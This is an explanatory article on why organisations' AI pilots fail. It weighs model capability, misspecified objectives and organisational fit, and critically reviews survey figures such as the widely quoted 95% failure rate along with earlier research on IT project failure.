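# Why AI Pilots Fail: Capability Limits, Misspecified Objectives and Organisational Fit

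## What an AI pilot is, and three explanations for why one fails

An AI pilot is a limited trial of an artificial intelligence system in real work, which an organisation runs to decide whether to adopt the system. A bank might let one team answer customers' emails with a chatbot for three months, or a hospital might try an image-reading program in a single clinic. If the trial goes well, the organisation moves the system into regular use, known as production. Companies and public bodies have run many pilots since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and made generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) familiar to managers.

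Many of those pilots do not produce a system that people keep using, and researchers, consultants and software sellers disagree about why. Some say the AI cannot do the work, others that project teams give it the wrong goal, and others that the organisation does not change enough to use it. The remedy depends on the cause, and waiting for a better model may not help a company whose real problem is a badly written brief.

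### From idea to production

Most projects begin with a hunch, for example that staff lose hours to reading long documents. Before a pilot, the organisation usually runs a proof of concept, a small experiment to find out whether the technology can do the task at all. *AI transition stages and dimensions*, part of guidance issued by Australia's Digital Transformation Agency in March 2026, follows one example through to production. In the proof of concept, an agency builds a tool that summarises policy documents and tries it on old case files. In the pilot, a small group of policy officers in one division uses the tool on redacted copies of real documents and comments on its accuracy and usability. In production, the whole agency has the tool, with links to the secure document stores and support from IT staff.

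| | Proof of concept | Pilot | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Internal teams or a test group | Real users in a limited setting | Everyone the system is meant for |
| Data | Synthetic, for privacy | Live or nearly live, with safeguards | Full live data |
| Measures | Technical performance | User feedback, effect on operations | Continuous operational measures |
| Tolerance of failure | High | Moderate | Low |
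| Question to settle | Is the idea feasible? | Is it worth scaling up? | Does the service keep delivering? |

American federal practice is similar. In *Starting an AI project*, the General Services Administration describes a progression from prototype to pilot to production, and advises agencies to evaluate a finished pilot against their own objectives before going further. For the yearly inventory of federal AI, the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has four statuses: pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired.

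Different people judge an AI project at different stages. Developers assess a proof of concept with technical tests, but managers decide whether it earns a pilot. During the pilot, users' comments and the effect on daily operations matter more, and a sponsor, the senior person who backs the project, decides about production. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Scenario 2* describes an agency that wanted to sort incoming correspondence automatically. Before building anything, its team agreed with business leaders to measure processing time, accuracy and staff workload. The leaders approved the pilot on those measures, and later approved production once the system had also met their requirements on risk and governance. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Scenario 5*, data scientists built a tool that searched the internet for companies with questionable registrations and showed it to a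 leadership team that did not understand how it worked. The leaders preferred the methods they knew, and the project stopped before any real user had tried the tool.

People judging a pilot may also learn less from a demonstration than they think. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested what a steering committee learns from watching a tool handle one document correctly. Ahuja ran six document tasks from regulated finance on four AI models with three levels of safeguards, giving 72 configurations, and repeated every run three times. To pass the demonstration bar, a configuration had to get one case entirely right once. The production bar required 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats, the same output for the same input, citations that occur in the source document, and a stated confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed the demonstration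 bar and 32 passed the production bar. A committee would have approved 25 configurations that failed the production bar, and the staff who relied on them would have found the faults. The size of this gap depends on one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs. The documents were also mostly synthetic and cleaner than real ones, which would tend to make the gap look smaller than it is.

### Five meanings of failure

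Writers on this subject use "failure" for at least five different things.

A system may never launch. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025 for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Only 25% said their organisation had moved 40% or more of its AI experiments into production. Experiments still under way count as not in production, so this measure overstates failure at organisations whose experiments are recent.

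Abandonment is narrower, because someone has to decide to stop. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) found in a survey of late 2024 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier, and that the average organisation had scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept. The rate in the American federal inventory for 2025 is much lower. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 uses, most of them still in pre-deployment or pilot, and roughly 9% retired. Part of the difference is that OMB applies "retired" only to a use that appeared in the previous year's inventory, so an idea that an agency takes up and drops between two inventories is not recorded.

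Some abandoned pilots served their purpose. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system now, wait for better models, or run a pilot. The pilot costs a limited sum and gives the firm knowledge it cannot get by waiting, such as how to prepare its data and check the output. Later the firm sees how good AI has become and deploys only if that pays. In this model, a pilot is worth more than waiting exactly when the expected value of what the firm learns exceeds the pilot's cost, and a firm that then declines to deploy has lost only that cost. A count of abandoned projects includes both these decisions and pilots that were wasteful.

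A system can also reach production and go unused. *Adoption Telemetry* (Damon A., 2026) cites ActivTrak monitoring data in which 57% of people who used AI at work spent under 1% of their working hours in AI tools, and only about 2% used AI consistently as part of their workflow. Hours are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters, and a tool that answers a hard question in one minute would score badly on this measure.

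A single survey can support a success rate of 80% or of 6%, depending on the measure. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among those who used AI in their jobs, 80% said that it had made them more productive. Of respondents whose organisations used AI, 44% said that their organisation was scaling it up. But only 37% attributed any effect on operating profit to AI, and about 6% met McKinsey's test for a high performer, which requires at least 5% of operating profit and "significant" value from AI. OMB asks agencies what benefits they expect, but the federal inventory has no field for the benefits they achieved.

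Finally, a system may do harm. According to Aktagon's *Most Organizations Still Pilot AI While High Performers Scale Through Workflow Redesign* (2025), a summary of McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), 51% of respondents reported at least one negative consequence of AI use, most commonly inaccuracy (32%). The survey's high performers reported more negative consequences than others did, since they also used AI in about twice as many ways. The same company can therefore count as a success if judged by profit but a failure if judged by harm.

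Writers switch between these meanings even when they cite the same number. In *The Deployment Wall*, Costa (2026) describes the widely quoted 95% failure rate from MIT's Project NANDA as the share of pilots with no measurable effect on profit and loss, while *The Three-Ring Architecture* (2026) describes it as the share of initiatives that fail to reach production.

### Three explanations, and a question for each

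Under any definition of failure, the explanations fall into three groups. A capability limit means the AI cannot do the task well enough even when people have stated it fully and correctly. A misspecified objective means the team built the system for the wrong goal or judged it by the wrong measure. The stated task, which is what someone wrote down or asked for, then differs from the intent, which is the result people wanted, including requirements nobody wrote down. Poor organisational fit means the system does not match the workflows, roles, data, incentives or lines of authority of the organisation using it.

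One can tell the three explanations apart by asking which single change would have made the pilot succeed: a better model, a corrected objective or a changed workflow.

Suppose a manufacturer's lawyers review several hundred supplier contracts a year before the company signs them, and the company pilots an AI tool to speed up the work. After three months, the lawyers have stopped opening the tool's reports.

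One explanation is a capability limit. Suppose the tool misreads clauses. A contract caps the supplier's liability "except for breaches of confidentiality", and the report gives the cap without the exception. The lawyers find two such errors in the first week and go back to reading everything themselves. A more accurate model would have saved this pilot. A better brief would not have helped, because the brief already asked for the right thing, and delivering the reports earlier would not have made them correct.

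Now suppose the tool reads every clause correctly. The project brief said "summarise each contract", and the tool produces a clear, accurate page. But the lawyers already know what supplier contracts usually contain. They wanted a list of the places where this one departs from the company's standard terms, and they must still read the contract to get it. Better summaries would not help them. The pilot needs a new brief because its objective was misspecified, though it would have scored well on a measure of summary quality.

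In the last version, the tool accurately lists the right departures, but it reads contracts from the archive, where the company files them after signing. Each report therefore describes risks the company has already accepted. The problem is organisational fit, so connecting the tool to the drafts folder would help, but a stronger model or a rewritten brief would not.

The lawyers behave the same way in all three versions. If asked in a survey whether its pilot had failed, the manufacturer would give the same answer each time, and might well give "the staff did not adopt it" as the reason.

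Real pilots seldom offer such clean comparisons, but organisations can run some of them with little effort, and replacing the model is often the easiest. In Ahuja's study, one of the four models, an open-weight one, scored 0.319 on reconciliation, the task of checking whether a closing balance follows from an opening balance and a list of transactions. The other three scored between 0.917 and 0.986 on the same documents. A firm that had piloted only the weak model might have concluded that AI cannot reconcile accounts. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context and principles* lists testing one model and declaring failure among the reasons why proofs of concept do not scale, along with unclear success criteria and ICT processes too rigid for AI development.

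### How the causes interact

The question works less well when more than one change would have rescued the pilot. In the lawyers' second version, a stronger model with the same poor brief might guess that lawyers who ask for a summary want the unusual terms, and put them at the top. Either a better model or a better brief would then have saved the pilot, and the label depends on which one the company could have obtained more easily. Later sections cover tests of whether stronger models do infer such things.

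*Position* (Singh, Bastos and Mulang', 2026) states formally that when the correct answer depends partly on outside information, such as a company database, and the input alone does not settle it, any system that sees only the input must sometimes be wrong, however capable it is. In the contract example, suppose that a 60-day payment clause breaks company policy for 30% of suppliers, depending on a supplier category that the contract never mentions. A tool that sees only the contract is right most often if it passes every such clause, but it will still be wrong for 30% of suppliers. To fix this, the company has to give the tool its supplier records, which is a matter of organisational fit.

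Workflow can also make up for a weak model, though people still have to check part of its output. In Ahuja's tests, when a tool stated no confidence in its answers, reviewers had no basis for checking only some of them. When Ahuja asked the same models to cite a source passage and state a confidence for each answer, the share that people had to check fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. The models' average accuracy fell from 0.962 to 0.948, but reviewers could better tell which answers to check.

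Tewari's model puts the interaction into a formula. The surplus from using AI is *A* × *k* × *m*, where *A* is the economic importance of the work, *k* the organisation's own capability and *m* the capability of the AI. Deployment pays when the surplus exceeds its cost. If *A* is 1, *k* is 2, *m* is 5 and the cost is 12, the surplus is 10 and the project fails. Raising *m* to 6.5 or *k* to 2.6 would rescue it, so the formula gives no basis for calling either one the true cause. If *k* were only 0.5, *m* would have to pass 24, and waiting for better models would be a poor plan. The multiplication is an assumption that Tewari, a venture investor, makes to reason about timing, not a finding from data. The model also has no separate term for a wrong objective, because *k* covers both choosing the task and redesigning the work around it.

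### The dispute over the usual cause

Most writers on enterprise AI attribute pilot failure to the organisation and not to the model. Damon A. finds this view among analysts, consultants and the trade press, who cite factors such as workflow, sponsorship and skills. ACT-IAC's *Pilots to Production* (2026), a white paper from an American association of government and industry technologists, attributes many pilot failures in public agencies to a lack of governance, security, commitment and change management. Tinkoff and colleagues note that 80% of users feel more productive, but only 37% of respondents see any effect on profit. They reason that if AI already helps individuals, what limits a company is its ability to absorb change. Their evidence for the individual gains is self-reported.

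Costa makes the case most fully, arguing that the leading models now score almost alike on public benchmarks and any company can pay to use them, so differences in companies' results must come from the companies themselves. An initiative also has to pass six gates in turn: choice of model, integration with existing systems, governance, redesign of the work, adoption by staff, and a measurable return. If 60% of initiatives passed each gate, only about 5% would pass all six.

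Both steps are weaker than they look. The similarity of the best models shows that choosing between them matters little, but leaves open whether any of them is good enough. If nearly all pilots fail, the cause could as easily be a fault common to every model as one common to every company. The six gates produce a low success rate whatever the reason pilots fail at them, and a governance team may stop a system because its output is unreliable. Costa, who works for the technology services firm HCLTech, offers the rates as illustrations and concedes that model quality may matter more for very small organisations with simple data.

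The opposing view is that many of these systems do not work well enough. Singh and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that companies use language models alone for tasks with fixed rules and exact answers, to which such models are badly suited, and that databases and explicit procedures should do the storing and computing. Ahuja measured performance and found that 22 of the 25 configurations that passed the demonstration bar but failed the production bar fell short on accuracy. But accuracy was the only fault in just two of them, and the results varied sharply by task. Every model extracted fixed fields from fund documents perfectly, while average accuracy on reconciliation was about 80%. Using the most advanced model would not always have solved the problem, since the mid-tier one did slightly better overall.

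Some of the disagreement is about labels. "Organisational" causes often include badly chosen goals as well as badly arranged workflows, which makes their share of failures look larger. Surveys can also record a capability limit as a different kind of problem. In S&P Global's results, the most common obstacles to AI projects were doubts about accuracy and tight budgets, at 29% each, followed by staff resistance at 28%. A lawyer who gives up on the contract tool after finding two misread clauses could be counted under staff resistance.

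## How often AI pilots fail, according to surveys

The most often quoted figure is that 95% of AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report for Project NANDA, a group at MIT, but the report's data do not support a 95% failure rate for pilots. Among the organisations in its sample that piloted a task-specific tool, about one in four succeeded. Larger surveys also suggest that far fewer than 95% of pilots fail, but they rely on managers' estimates, because nobody has followed a large set of pilots from start to finish.

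### Where the 95% comes from

Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They reported separately on how far organisations had got with general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and with tools that a company builds or buys for a specific task.

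| Share of organisations that had | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted them | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

The 95% is every organisation that did not succeed with a task-specific tool, including the 40% that never looked at one and another 40% that looked but ran no pilot. Rob Wiblin, a presenter at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares the headline to counting people who have never been on a date among the failed marriages. Of the 20% that ran a pilot, 5 out of 20 succeeded, a rate of 25%. The same calculation for chatbots gives 40 out of 50, or 80%.

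The sample is also very small. Challapally and colleagues call the funnel figures "directionally accurate" and say that they come from individual interviews, which suggests that the percentages are out of the 52 organisations. Five per cent of 52 is two or three organisations. If three succeeded, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced this result, runs from about 1% to 16%. The 25% is even less certain, because a fifth of 52 is only about ten organisations, and three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%. These intervals account only for chance. Organisations that agree to discuss their AI projects may also differ from those that refuse, as Challapally and colleagues acknowledge.

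The survey also counts organisations rather than pilots, so a bank that ran twelve pilots and kept one tool would count once, as a success. The interviewers asked executives how many generative AI pilots they had launched since January 2024 and how many were now running at scale. But the published report gives no totals, so it contains no failure rate per pilot.

It is also unclear what the successful 5% achieved. Challapally and colleagues variously describe them as organisations that reached production, as pilots "extracting millions in value" and as enterprises with AI integrated into workflows at scale. Beside the chart, they count a task-specific tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, they define success as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators. A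 tool that saves thirty people ten minutes a day might meet the appendix's definition but not the one beside the chart.

Wiblin objects that the stricter test counts a project as a failure even if it breaks even or is on course to make money next year. This is a fair criticism of the definition beside the chart, and Challapally and colleagues concede that observing projects for six months may understate success.

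Another pair of figures in the same report is hard to reconcile with either 5% or 25%. Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33% of the time. Any average of those two rates would be at least 33%. Perhaps the standard for success was looser here. Or the percentages may be shares of all successful deployments, since a table labels them as shares of deployments and they add up to nearly 100. In that case they show how the successful tools divided between bought and built, and a company could not infer its own chances from them. Challapally and colleagues say that they lack precise data on the total number of initiatives, which is needed to calculate a success rate. Their advice to buy tools instead of building them therefore has weak support.

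### What the people interviewed blamed

Challapally and colleagues also asked executives and frontline users to rate, from one to ten, how often they faced each of five barriers. Unwillingness to adopt new tools scored highest, and concerns about the quality of the model's output came second. The other three were poor user experience, lack of executive sponsorship and difficult change management.

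From this and their interviews, they conclude that model quality does not explain why some pilots succeed and others fail. They think the core problem is that most tools do not retain feedback, adapt to their surroundings or improve with use. The second-highest barrier fits poorly with that conclusion. They argue that people who distrust their employer's AI tools often like ChatGPT, even when the two run on similar models, so the problem must be in what surrounds the model.

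One corporate lawyer's account gives some support to this. Her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting. The tool produced rigid summaries that she could hardly customise, whereas she could guide ChatGPT and try again until she had what she needed. The vendor said its product used the same technology. If so, a better model would not have solved the problem. Somebody else had decided in advance what the tool's summaries should contain, while ChatGPT let her work out what she wanted as she went along. This is a specification mismatch, much like the second version of the contract example.

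The same lawyer would not rely on ChatGPT for sensitive contracts because it did not remember her clients' preferences or her earlier edits, so she had to supply the background again each time. This complaint is harder to classify, because the missing memory could be a capability limit or the result of nobody connecting the system to the firm's records.

Wiblin reads the barrier ratings differently. He argues that because reluctance to adopt new tools came top, pilots mostly stalled for a familiar organisational reason and not because they were going badly. The ratings cannot establish that either, because people may be reluctant to adopt a tool that performs badly. The lawyer was unwilling to adopt the $50,000 tool because it gave her worse results.

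Challapally and colleagues recommend agents that remember and learn, name NANDA among the frameworks that will make them possible, and warn that companies have little time left to choose. According to Wiblin, the people behind the report are an MIT professor and a postdoctoral fellow who both work on agent frameworks, a Microsoft product manager who works on AI agents, and the founder of a startup that is commercialising them. He objects that they disclosed no conflict of interest. They put NANDA's name on the cover, acknowledge the collaboration in an appendix and list the study's limitations at some length, but they do not present the connection as an interest in the result. The funnel figures could still be sound. The interest matters more for the conclusion about learning, which depends most on interpretation and directly supports the case for the product.

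Few people could check any of this when the number spread. According to Wiblin, the August 2025 *Fortune* article that made it famous reported 150 interviews and 350 survey responses, two to three times the real figures. Readers had to request the report itself through an online form.

### The larger surveys of managers

S&P Global's finding that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives comes from a larger sample and a clearer question. The company surveyed 1,006 people between 21 October and 25 November 2024. *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (Johnston, 2025), S&P Global's first account of the results, describes them as mid-level and senior professionals from IT and business departments in North America and Europe. The survey asked what percentage of their organisation's AI projects in proof of concept were abandoned before production,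 "to the best of your knowledge". The 42% are presumably those who answered more than half. The average answer was 46%, so by respondents' own estimates the typical organisation continued with about half of its proofs of concept.

The rise from 17% to 42% in one year came as companies were putting far more AI to use. S&P Global reports that the share of organisations with generative AI in production rose from 41% to 60% over the same period, when they had forecast 47%. A company that starts many quick experiments will drop many of them. Johnston attributes the rise in failures to this haste and notes that the rate had been falling in earlier years.

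The results S&P Global has published from the next edition of the survey do not show whether 42% was a peak, because they cover different questions. In *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026), respondents estimated that, on average, 46% of the AI initiatives their organisations had launched in the past year were on track to pay for themselves within 12 months, and that 37% were live and delivering value. This 46% is a success rate, unlike the previous year's 46%, which was an abandonment rate. In *Agentic AI Use Cases*, a podcast on the same survey, Hanselman and Johnston (2026) say that most projects are seen as delivering value but that many remain in limited deployment. The 63% that were not live and delivering value therefore cannot all be failures, because some are still moving forward.

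Deloitte asked leaders to estimate what percentage of their organisation's AI experiments, including pilots and test cases, had moved into production. While 25% said that 40% or more had, 54% expected to reach that level in the next three to six months. Every organisation in the sample already had at least one AI system in daily use, which excluded companies whose pilots had all failed. This would tend to make the results look better than they are for companies in general, partly offsetting the effect of counting unfinished experiments as not in production.

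The McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues drew answers from 97 countries, weighted by each country's share of world output. It measured how far organisations had got with adopting AI, but not how many pilots they dropped. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of AI-using organisations that were scaling AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%, and the share still piloting rose from 30% to 34%. The proportion of respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI stayed at 37%. New deployments may take longer than a year to affect profit, or companies may be scaling systems that are not worth much. The survey did not follow individual deployments, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

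### Firm-level data and records of use

A more basic problem with surveys of executives is that the respondents may not be executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which impostors made up as many as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups. Its own data come mainly from panels run by the central banks of the United States, Britain and Germany, with a university panel in Australia. In the American and British panels, staff recruit executives by telephone, confirm their positions and companies, and do not pay them to respond.

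Nearly 6,000 executives responded to a survey between November 2025 and January 2026. AI was used by 69% of their firms, most commonly to generate text. But 89% of the executives said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment.

This is not a failure rate of 89%. The three years began around the release of ChatGPT, before most of these firms could have deployed much generative AI, and firms that do not use AI at all probably account for part of the figure. A firm also counts as using AI if a few people draft emails with a chatbot, which would not be expected to have a visible effect on its sales. The executives who used AI themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week. For the next three years they predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4%, which is easy to miss in one firm's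 accounts. The study does show that large effects on whole firms were rare by the start of 2026, even though AI was widely used.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues | 52 organisations, early 2025 | Progress with task-specific tools | 20% had piloted one, 5% had succeeded |
| S&P Global | 1,006 professionals, late 2024 | Proofs of concept abandoned before production | 46% on average |
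| De Lima and colleagues | About 1,000 respondents whose organisations invest in AI | Past year's initiatives now live and delivering value | 37% on average |
| Deloitte | 3,235 leaders at organisations with AI in daily use, 2025 | Experiments moved into production | 40% or more, at 25% of organisations |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in 97 countries, mid-2026 | Effect on operating profit | 37% reported some |
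| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, winter 2025–26 | Effect on sales per employee | 89% reported none |

The number of companies that use AI, and so could have a failed pilot, is uncertain. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three estimates. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents report regular AI use in at least one business function. Ramp, a company that processes business spending, found that 55.9% of its American customers paid for an AI product in September 2026. In the US Census Bureau's representative survey in the spring of 2026, 19.8% of American businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. Benaich explains that the estimates cover different populations and measure different things, so the gaps do not show that any of them is wrong. McKinsey's respondents work disproportionately for large companies, while most American businesses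 are small. Payment records miss free tools and include unused subscriptions.

Usage records don't rely on managers' guesses about what staff do with AI. Damon A. Young cites ActivTrak's tracking of more than 120,000 workers, which is the source of the 2% figure for consistent use. In that data, 82% of people who used AI were still using it a quarter later. This evidence suggests that people seldom give up AI altogether, but most use it lightly.

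The level of adoption shown in usage records depends heavily on the threshold for counting someone as a user. Microsoft counts someone as an active user of Copilot, its AI assistant, after one deliberate action in 28 days. It also publishes a stricter scheme, in which habitual users have used Copilot in at least nine weeks out of twelve and power users also average fifteen actions a week. A company could therefore report a successful rollout or a disappointing one from the same logs. Young proposes five stages of adoption that software could compute from such logs, but has tested them only on synthetic data and says the thresholds still need checking against real outcomes. Logs also don't record why somebody stopped, so the lawyer who abandoned the $50,000 tool would appear only as an inactive licence.

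### Forecasts, sellers' surveys and garbled numbers

Some figures cited alongside these surveys are predictions. Gartner, a technology research firm, predicted in 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027. Young points out that the only data Gartner disclosed with the prediction came from a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about their investment plans. Gartner did not explain how it arrived at 40%. The forecast may prove right, but nobody has yet counted the cancelled projects.

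Companies' predictions about themselves also call for caution. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. In the 2026 survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that only 14% reported a reduction. More than half of Deloitte's respondents expected to pass the 40% mark within six months, and they may have been similarly optimistic about speed.

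Software sellers also publish surveys, usually about the problem their product solves. MarTech Series' *81% of Enterprises Report AI Initiatives Delayed, Scaled Back, or Abandoned* reports a survey by Transcend, which sells software for managing permission to use customer data. Transcend surveyed 228 senior leaders at companies with at least 5,000 employees, and 81% reported that gaps in data permissions and governance had delayed, scaled back or ended AI initiatives. A one-month delay counts the same as a cancellation in this figure. Because the finding covers only one cause, it doesn't show whether data permissions mattered more than inaccurate output or a bad brief.

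Reports often introduce errors when they repeat sound figures. S&P Global finished collecting its data in November 2024, and Johnston published the results on 13 January 2025. Yet CIO Dive reported that failures had risen "this year compared to 2024", and *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025), published in *Fortune* that June, dated the 42% to "so far this year". This error makes the evidence look a year newer than it is. This matters because the projects in the survey used AI from 2024 or earlier, and the systems of late 2026 complete far more paid work.

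Deloitte's finding that 25% of organisations have moved 40% or more of their experiments into production tends to be misreported as "25% of pilots reach production", which is a different claim. If every organisation ran the same number of experiments, Deloitte's figure would be compatible with an overall share anywhere from 10% to nearly 55%. The share would be 10% if the leading quarter of organisations had each moved exactly 40% of their experiments into production and the rest had moved none. It would be close to 55% if the leading quarter had moved all of theirs and the rest just under 40%. Deloitte also loosened the wording slightly, using "pilots" in its press release where the survey question had "experiments".

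There seems to be no RAND Corporation study of 2,400 AI projects, though some writers cite one for a failure rate of about 80%. Sneider (2026) attributes the figure of more than 2,400 initiatives to the consultancy Pertama Partners. RAND's 2024 work on AI failure consists of interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers, and its 80% is an estimate RAND quoted from elsewhere.

### How ordinary IT projects compare

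Software projects had a reputation for failure long before generative AI, and the argument over that reputation was similar. In its first CHAOS report, in 1994, the Standish Group, an American research firm, classed 16% of software projects as successful, meaning they finished on time, on budget and with all the planned features. Another 53% finished late, over budget or with features missing, and organisations cancelled the remaining 31%. The average cost overrun was 189%. For years afterwards, consultants, academics and government advisers quoted these numbers as normal for the industry.

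Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006), in *How large are software cost overruns?*, found that Standish's 189% was far higher than the figures in other surveys of software costs. They also found signs that Standish had asked executives to share stories of failure, which would have filled the sample with bad projects. In the same year Robert Glass, a veteran software engineer and writer, questioned how failure could be as common as Standish reported when so much software plainly worked.

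In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) applied the Chaos Report's definition of success to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects and concluded that it measures how well people estimate, not how well projects turn out. Under this definition, a team that asks for twice the money it needs counts as a success because it finishes within budget, while a team that forecasts honestly and runs slightly over does not, even if its software is excellent and people use it for twenty years.

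Standish's measure and the effect on profit within six months are both proxies for a good outcome, and both can class a useful system as a failure. Companies normally start an IT project intending to finish it, but they run a proof of concept to find out whether to go on. S&P Global's higher figure, 46% of proofs of concept abandoned against Standish's 31% of projects cancelled, therefore does not show that AI is the riskier technology.

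Better evidence on IT projects came from budgets. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared planned with actual costs for 1,471 projects. The average overrun was 27%, far below the earlier figure of 189%, but one project in six overran by an average of 200%. A failure rate alone would have hidden these large overruns, because it counts a project that slips by a few weeks the same as one that endangers the company. The large AI surveys measure the share of projects companies dropped, not what each one cost. S&P Global's question would therefore give ten abandoned $20,000 pilots ten times the weight of one abandoned $20 million rollout, even though the pilots are a much cheaper way to learn.

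### What executives' answers cannot show about causes

Surveys differ on the leading cause of failure. For the people Challapally and colleagues surveyed, it was unwillingness to adopt new tools. S&P Global's respondents most often named doubts about accuracy and tight budgets. The leaders Deloitte surveyed thought workers' lack of skills was the biggest barrier to building AI into existing work, and Transcend's findings concerned data permissions. Part of the variation must come from the questions, since respondents choose among the answers they are offered.

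None of these lists has a wrongly chosen objective at the top. It is not among the five barriers that Challapally and colleagues asked about, or S&P Global's five most common challenges. This may be because the mistake is rare, but the people answering are often those who would have chosen the objective. Deloitte accepted only respondents who influenced, made or managed their organisation's decisions about AI, and such people can more easily notice that staff lack skills than that the project brief was wrong. Staff who do not want a tool because it does the wrong job will look to executives like staff who resist change.

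Executives may also be too far from the work to know how employees use AI or how it affects them. Of the companies in the NANDA sample, 40% had bought an official chatbot subscription, but over 90% had workers who regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, often without the IT department's knowledge. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 47% of middle managers and individual contributors had experienced some strain from AI, such as mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

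Comparing successful companies with the rest does not show whether organisational changes cause success. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, against a quarter of other respondents, and advocates of the organisational explanation rely heavily on such results. Redesign may well increase profit, but companies are also more likely to redesign workflows around a system that has already worked, and capable, well-funded companies may be more likely both to redesign and to profit. There were only 92 high performers, classified by their own estimates of AI's contribution to profit.

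S&P Global's data have the same problem. Respondents whose organisations had above-average failure rates were 36% more likely than the whole sample to name staff resistance as a concern. The company infers that these organisations had communicated badly or aimed AI at the wrong uses. It is equally possible that staff resisted because they had already seen several AI projects fail. Organisations with fewer failures considered more factors when choosing projects (4.9 on average, against 4.2) and were more likely to check whether they had the data (54% against 42%). This is some evidence that careful selection helps, though careful organisations probably do many other things well too.

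De Lima and colleagues report that the share of respondents who completely trust AI models from outside suppliers fell from 24% in 2023 to 16% in 2026, although the models improved enormously over that period. Companies may have moved on to harder tasks, where errors are more common, raised their expectations, or seen for the first time how a model performs on company data. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, but a respondent's choice of "mostly trust" over "completely trust" doesn't show which one applies.

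## What research on failed computer systems explains

Information systems is the academic field that studies how organisations use computers. Since the 1970s its researchers have asked why staff abandon systems that work, and why some systems that staff use bring no benefit. They often interview people on every side of a single case, which reveals disagreements that a survey of executives misses. Most of their cases concern accounting packages, hospital records or government databases, but one discussed below is a hospital's pilot of an early form of AI.

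### Four kinds of failure

Sarosa and Zowghi's *Recover from information system failure* summarises the four kinds of failure that Kalle Lyytinen and Rudy Hirschheim identified in their 1987 review of research on failed systems. In a correspondence failure, the finished system does not meet its objectives. In a process failure, the developers cannot produce a working system, or they overrun their budget or schedule. In an interaction failure, people hardly use the system or have serious trouble with it. In an expectation failure, the system does not meet the expectations of some group with a stake in it.

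Expectation failure matters most for AI pilots because expectations may not be written down anywhere, whereas an organisation can check for the other three failures against its requirements, budget and usage logs. Suppose the contract tool summarises each contract exactly as the brief asked, arrives on time, and gets daily use because company policy requires it. There is no correspondence, process or interaction failure, yet the tool still fails the lawyers, who wanted a list of unusual terms.

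The category is very broad, however. Every large system disappoints somebody, and even an executive's belief in a salesman's promise to halve costs counts as an expectation. An evaluator has to say whose expectation the system failed to meet and whether it was reasonable.

Sarosa and Zowghi describe a system that is a failure under some definitions but not others. A maker of stone furniture in Central Java ordered a web catalogue to reach foreign buyers. The developer delivered it on time and on budget, and the owner said it was what he had expected, but no new customers came. The owner had forgotten how to answer emails sent through the site and admitted he was reluctant to learn again, but he kept paying for maintenance because he was proud of having a website. Sarosa and Zowghi class this as an interaction failure. It is not a failure under the definition Chris Sauer proposed in 1993,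 in which a system fails only when its development or operation stops and its supporters are dissatisfied, typically because flaws have built up that nobody will pay to correct.

Sauer's definition would therefore miss an AI pilot that nobody uses but a sponsor keeps funding. It would also exclude a pilot that a company is content to stop after learning that the idea would not be profitable.

### Who gives the verdict

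Kurt Linberg, a software practitioner and doctoral student, interviewed the eight developers of a medical instrument's software. The project had taken 27 months instead of 14 and cost several times its budget. Five called it the most successful project they had worked on, and the other three ranked it second. Robert Glass described the study in *Evolving a New Theory of Project Success* (Communications of the ACM, 1999).

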